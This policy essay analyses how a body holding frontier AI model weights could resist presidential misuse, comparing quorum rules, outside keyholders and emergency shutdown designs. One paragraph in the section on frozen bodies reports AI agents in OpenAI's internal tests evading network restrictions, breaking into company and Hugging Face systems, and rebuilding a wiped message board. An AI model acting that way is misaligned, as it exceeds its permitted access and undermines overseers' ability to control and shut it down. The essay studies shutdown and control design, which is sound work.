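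*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, proposes a real custodian. The United States and eight allies would build the most advanced AI together. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each country a part, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but not the release or deployment of a model. Leaders of all nine countries could use kill switches at the data centers. These measures are explicitly meant to guard against the United States taking over the project, but they are weaker than they look because half the data centers running the model would be on American soil.

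### One demand under four sets of rules

An example shows how much the rules matter. Suppose a five-member custody body has a chair and two other members from the president's party and two members from the opposition. It holds a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, and the law allows the model to be used only to find and repair flaws in American networks. Two months before an election, the president demands to use the model to read the other campaign's email. The chair is willing, but the other four members refuse.

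The counts below also assume that the president's party controls the Senate and that new appointees would do as he asks. They leave out the staff who run the machines, because the president would need their cooperation under any of the rules.

**Enforceable for-cause protection.** Three votes are enough to approve a use, as on an ordinary five-member commission, so the president needs two more votes. If he cannot persuade his two party colleagues, he has to find cause to remove them, give them notice and a hearing, defend the dismissals in court, nominate two successors, get them through the Senate and hold a new vote. Lisa Cook's case suggests that this could take more than a year. This scenario is mostly a benchmark, because courts would probably not uphold such protection for an AI body today.

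**At-will removal with a majority-in-office quorum.** The president fires the four members who refused. The chair, now the only member in office, is a quorum and approves the request alone. The president has to fire all four, since a single remaining opponent could tie the vote.

**At-will removal with a fixed quorum and release threshold of four.** The president can still fire anyone, but if he fires two members the body can no longer act. He needs three new votes. Two can come from replacing the members of his own party who refused. His party already holds the three seats it is allowed, so for the third he must replace an opponent with a friendly independent. The Senate must confirm all three nominees. It can confirm them together, so a reasonable guess is that the process would take six months, about as long as it took to replace Christopher Hanson, by which time the election would be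 over.

Another design keeps the same rules but places some keys outside federal office. The model will not run for a new purpose unless two of three outside keyholders, perhaps a university, an insurer and an allied government, also agree. The president cannot fire them, and the Senate cannot confirm replacements. If they refused, he would have to persuade them, threaten them, seize their keys or get Congress to change the law.

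| Rules | Steps after the refusal | Who has to agree | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection | 6: hearings, dismissals, lawsuits, nominations, confirmations, vote | 3 members, a Senate majority and the courts | More than a year |
| At-will, majority-in-office quorum | 2: dismissals, vote | 1 member | Hours |
| At-will, fixed quorum and threshold of four | 4: dismissals, nominations, confirmations, vote | 4 members and a Senate majority | About six months |
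| The same, with outside keys | 5: the same four, then outside approval | 4 members, a Senate majority and 2 outsiders | More than six months, possibly indefinite |

The ranking changes if all three members of the president's party are willing to approve his request. For-cause protection then has no effect, because he doesn't need to remove anyone, and the commission approves the request three to two the same day. If approval requires four votes, he is still one vote short and has to replace an opponent, which again takes about six months. Because tenure protection helps only members who are inclined to refuse, a threshold above one party's share of the seats is useful when the whole party is inclined to agree.

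A president could still overcome the four-vote threshold by threatening to dismiss members. If three of the four members who refused gave in, the president would not need a Senate vote.

Members of a president's own party have refused him before. In *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter*, Slaughter (2026), the fired commissioner, recalls reports that Trump pressed Joseph Simons, the Republican chairman of the FTC during Trump's first term, to police political speech. Simons declined, and Slaughter thinks he could do so because Trump, who was facing re-election, was not yet willing to ignore the law and fire him. She contrasts this with the agency's conduct since the 2025 firings, including a case against the media watchdog Media Matters that a court threw out on free-speech grounds.

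Slaughter lost the lawsuit that ended removal protection, so she is not a neutral witness, and a different chairman might have brought the same case even with full job security. But she points out that removal protection also covers the president's own appointees, which discussions of party balance tend to miss. In the example, the outcome depends on two of those appointees.

The president's request is illegal in all four cases, and a vote to approve it would not make it lawful. Criminal penalties like those in Khanna's bill might make members and engineers hesitate. However, a president can pardon federal crimes, and Kornbluh notes that in November Trump called a pardon for Nvidia's chief executive "always an option". Congress could let states prosecute too, since a president cannot pardon state crimes. A lock that needs an outsider's key is probably a better safeguard, because it works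 even if nobody inside fears prosecution.

### What a frozen body still has to do

A body that cannot release a model may also be unable to repair or stop one. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A custody body that had to wait six months for the Senate before shutting down such a system would be dangerous.

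High thresholds cost time even when every seat is full. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member can be reached within an hour nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least three of five is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.99.

The chance of reaching at least four is

5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.92.

If the rules also require two of three outside keyholders, who are just as easy to reach, that adds a factor of

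3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 0.97,

and the combined chance falls to about 0.89. The body would fail to assemble enough people within the hour about one time in nine, compared with fewer than one in a hundred under a three-vote rule. That is a small price when the question is whether to hand over weights. It is far too high for an emergency shutdown.

The threshold should therefore depend on how easily someone can reverse a mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for serious ones, such as resuming training after a pause. In her project any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and so could the president, but only the board could approve a restart if lower levels had not resolved the problem. Each action also needs its own default for when the body lacks a quorum. One possible set of rules would be:

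| Action | Who can approve it | What happens without a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the weights or allow a new use | Four members and two outside keyholders | The model stays locked |
| Renew a use the body has already approved | Four members | Permission ends on a date set in advance |
| Repair storage and security systems | Two senior engineers, who must notify every member and keyholder | The repair goes ahead |
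| Move the weights away from danger | The head of security and one outside keyholder | The move goes ahead |
| Shut the model down | Any member or the engineer on duty | The model stops |
| Restart it | Four members | The model stays off |

The rules would need to define "repair" carefully. Replacing a faulty lock is a repair, but retraining the model could remove its safeguards, which would amount to approving a new use. Changes to the weights should require the same votes as a release.

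Letting one person stop the model also creates a risk of sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse would allow the first halt without question but require senior approval to extend it beyond about an hour. A custody body without a quorum would have nobody senior enough to approve an extension. If hospitals or power companies relied on the model to defend their networks, leaving it off for six months could do serious harm, so the statute might let the outside keyholders restart it for uses the members had already approved.

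OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) chooses the opposite default for a different kind of body. The company wants the Commerce Department's testing center to evaluate the most capable models before release but not to block them. If the center misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead without penalty. This is a reasonable protection for developers if the center is understaffed, but at a custody body the same default would give a president a reason to empty the seats. Kornbluh's automatic rules are a better model, because companies would still face rules Congress had already chosen if the agency did nothing.

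The Kill Switch Act would avoid the quorum problem by giving the shutdown power to a Cabinet secretary. The power to shut down a model is less worrying than the power to use it, but the president can fire the secretary at will, and an administration could switch off a company's product to punish it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend writing the conditions for a stop in advance, as stock exchanges do for halting trading after a steep fall. They also want someone to test the stop under independent observation, because a stop is unproven until someone has used or tested it.

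### Witnesses and delay without tenure

Supporters of commissions argue that having several members is useful even if the president can fire them all. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips calls his proposed two-party quorum a "speed-bump". He thinks it is compatible with *Slaughter* because it would not protect anyone's job, but opposition members would be present even when they lost every vote.

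Slaughter illustrates their value with two settlements. In 2019 the FTC let Facebook settle a privacy case for $5 billion, and she and another Democrat dissented because they thought the settlement would not deter the company. She did not suspect political pressure, and the public could see from her dissent that she had not alleged any. In 2025, after her dismissal, the FTC settled its case against Amazon, which had donated to Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom. Slaughter says she does not know whether the settlement was a favor, because she could no longer see the confidential evidence.

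Andrew Ferguson, who stayed on as chairman, made a similar argument a week before the firings. He said dissents were useful to markets, courts and litigants, and that he had written more than 400 pages of them as a minority member. According to Slaughter, Ferguson and his remaining colleague did not publish their first disagreement until late July 2026, and it was brief.

This is good evidence that opposition members tell the public things it would not otherwise learn, but it also shows how easily a president can remove them. The firings themselves would still alert the public. Reporters would notice within hours if a president had to dismiss four members to get a model, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required no dismissals. If the quorum were a majority of members in office, the public would learn of the firings at about the time the president got the model, while a fixed quorum would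 give Congress, courts and voters months to respond. They might still do nothing, as the Senate did when it kept confirming Republicans to commissions with no Democrats.

### Legitimacy for presidential control

A commission could also make things worse by looking more independent than it is. Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that independence was always partly an illusion, since commissioners faced rewards for obeying a president and risks for defying him long before anyone fired them. He would leave political decisions openly to elected institutions and protect only the measurement of what models can do. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private testing organizations, so he has an interest in this proposal.

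The FTC's claim to override some state AI laws, which Branch linked to the administration's own plan, fits his concern. The claim may carry more weight from a body that many people still think of as bipartisan than it would from the White House.

A custody commission could also make it easier for a president to gain control of frontier models. Developers might trust a bipartisan board enough to hand over models that they would never give to a Cabinet department. If four companies did so, a president who previously had to pressure four sets of executives would need only one loyal commissioner under the majority-in-office rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) repeats a general warning that governments can use control over computing power to "prop up the powerful".

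This argument is decisive against a custody body with members the president can fire at will and a quorum that shrinks, because that body would gather the models in one place and leave them less protected than before. It is much weaker against a body with a fixed threshold and keys held outside it, where a president would still face more obstacles than he does today. Even then, the statute should say plainly that the president can fire the members, so that developers know what they are relying on.

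### Unelected keyholders

Others think the custodians would be more dangerous than the president. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) notes that independent commissions made binding rules outside the usual chain of presidential accountability. If using the model required four of five votes, any two members could block a lawful use that the president, Congress and most voters wanted. A foreign intelligence service could keep the model idle by bribing or blackmailing just two members. Four corrupt members might be tempted to use the model themselves.

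In September, Trump made an extreme case for presidential control when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Gadinis). OpenAI argues more moderately that democratic governments, not companies alone, must set the rules for AI. But it would still let developers make the final decision to release a model, which is slightly inconsistent with that principle.

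The democratic objection is serious when the custodians have wide discretion. It has little force in the example, because Congress, which is also elected, has forbidden the use the president wants. The members who refuse him are enforcing a law, and he can ask Congress to change it. Members should therefore have little discretion. A statute could list the permitted uses and have members decide only whether a request fits one of them, not whether it would be good for the country.

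Custodians would also have to answer for their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record of each important decision, including who made it and any warnings they received. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence. For a custody body, this could mean publishing how many requests it received, how many it refused and who voted for each approval. Outside keyholders would guard against corrupt members as well as against the president.

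### Private and divided custody

*Slaughter* has made private oversight more attractive to some scholars. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, points to the Anthropic episode in June and argues for auditors whose leaders a president cannot dismiss "by letter on a Friday evening". He would still have a federal agency oversee them, and he thinks complete independence is neither possible nor desirable.

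He also gives evidence that private checkers can fail. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and improved monitoring, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. A custody body should therefore not let developers choose or pay the outside keyholders. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to check its chief executive, but Gadinis writes that it "dissolved on contact with him".

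A private custodian is easier to restrain than a government project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that a government can take control of a company that is becoming too powerful, but nobody within the country can do the same to the government. The same power also makes it easier for the government to seize a model from a private custodian. It may not even need force, since *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes emerging federal purchasing standards that require "irrevocable government use rights". A developer that sold a model on those terms could have given up the right to refuse government use before any custodian received the model.

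Dividing custody among governments would make seizure harder. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or country. Under Forethought's plan, a president would need the cooperation of five other governments to decrypt a model, and he could not fire or replace them. Forethought lists more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets among the plan's drawbacks. Congress would also have to accept that foreign governments could stop the United States from using its most powerful defensive tool. That seems unlikely unless those governments had something the United States badly needed, such as advanced chips.

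Developers could also lock a model earlier, during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt the model so that nobody could run it outside approved sites without a key from an oversight body, or from several parties together. But the lab that trained the model could misuse it internally, so outside keyholders can reliably refuse a president only if the developer has given up its own working copy. Forethought's plan comes closest to requiring that, because its members would have to stop training frontier models anywhere else. None of the American regulators proposed in 2026 would ask a developer to give up its working copy.
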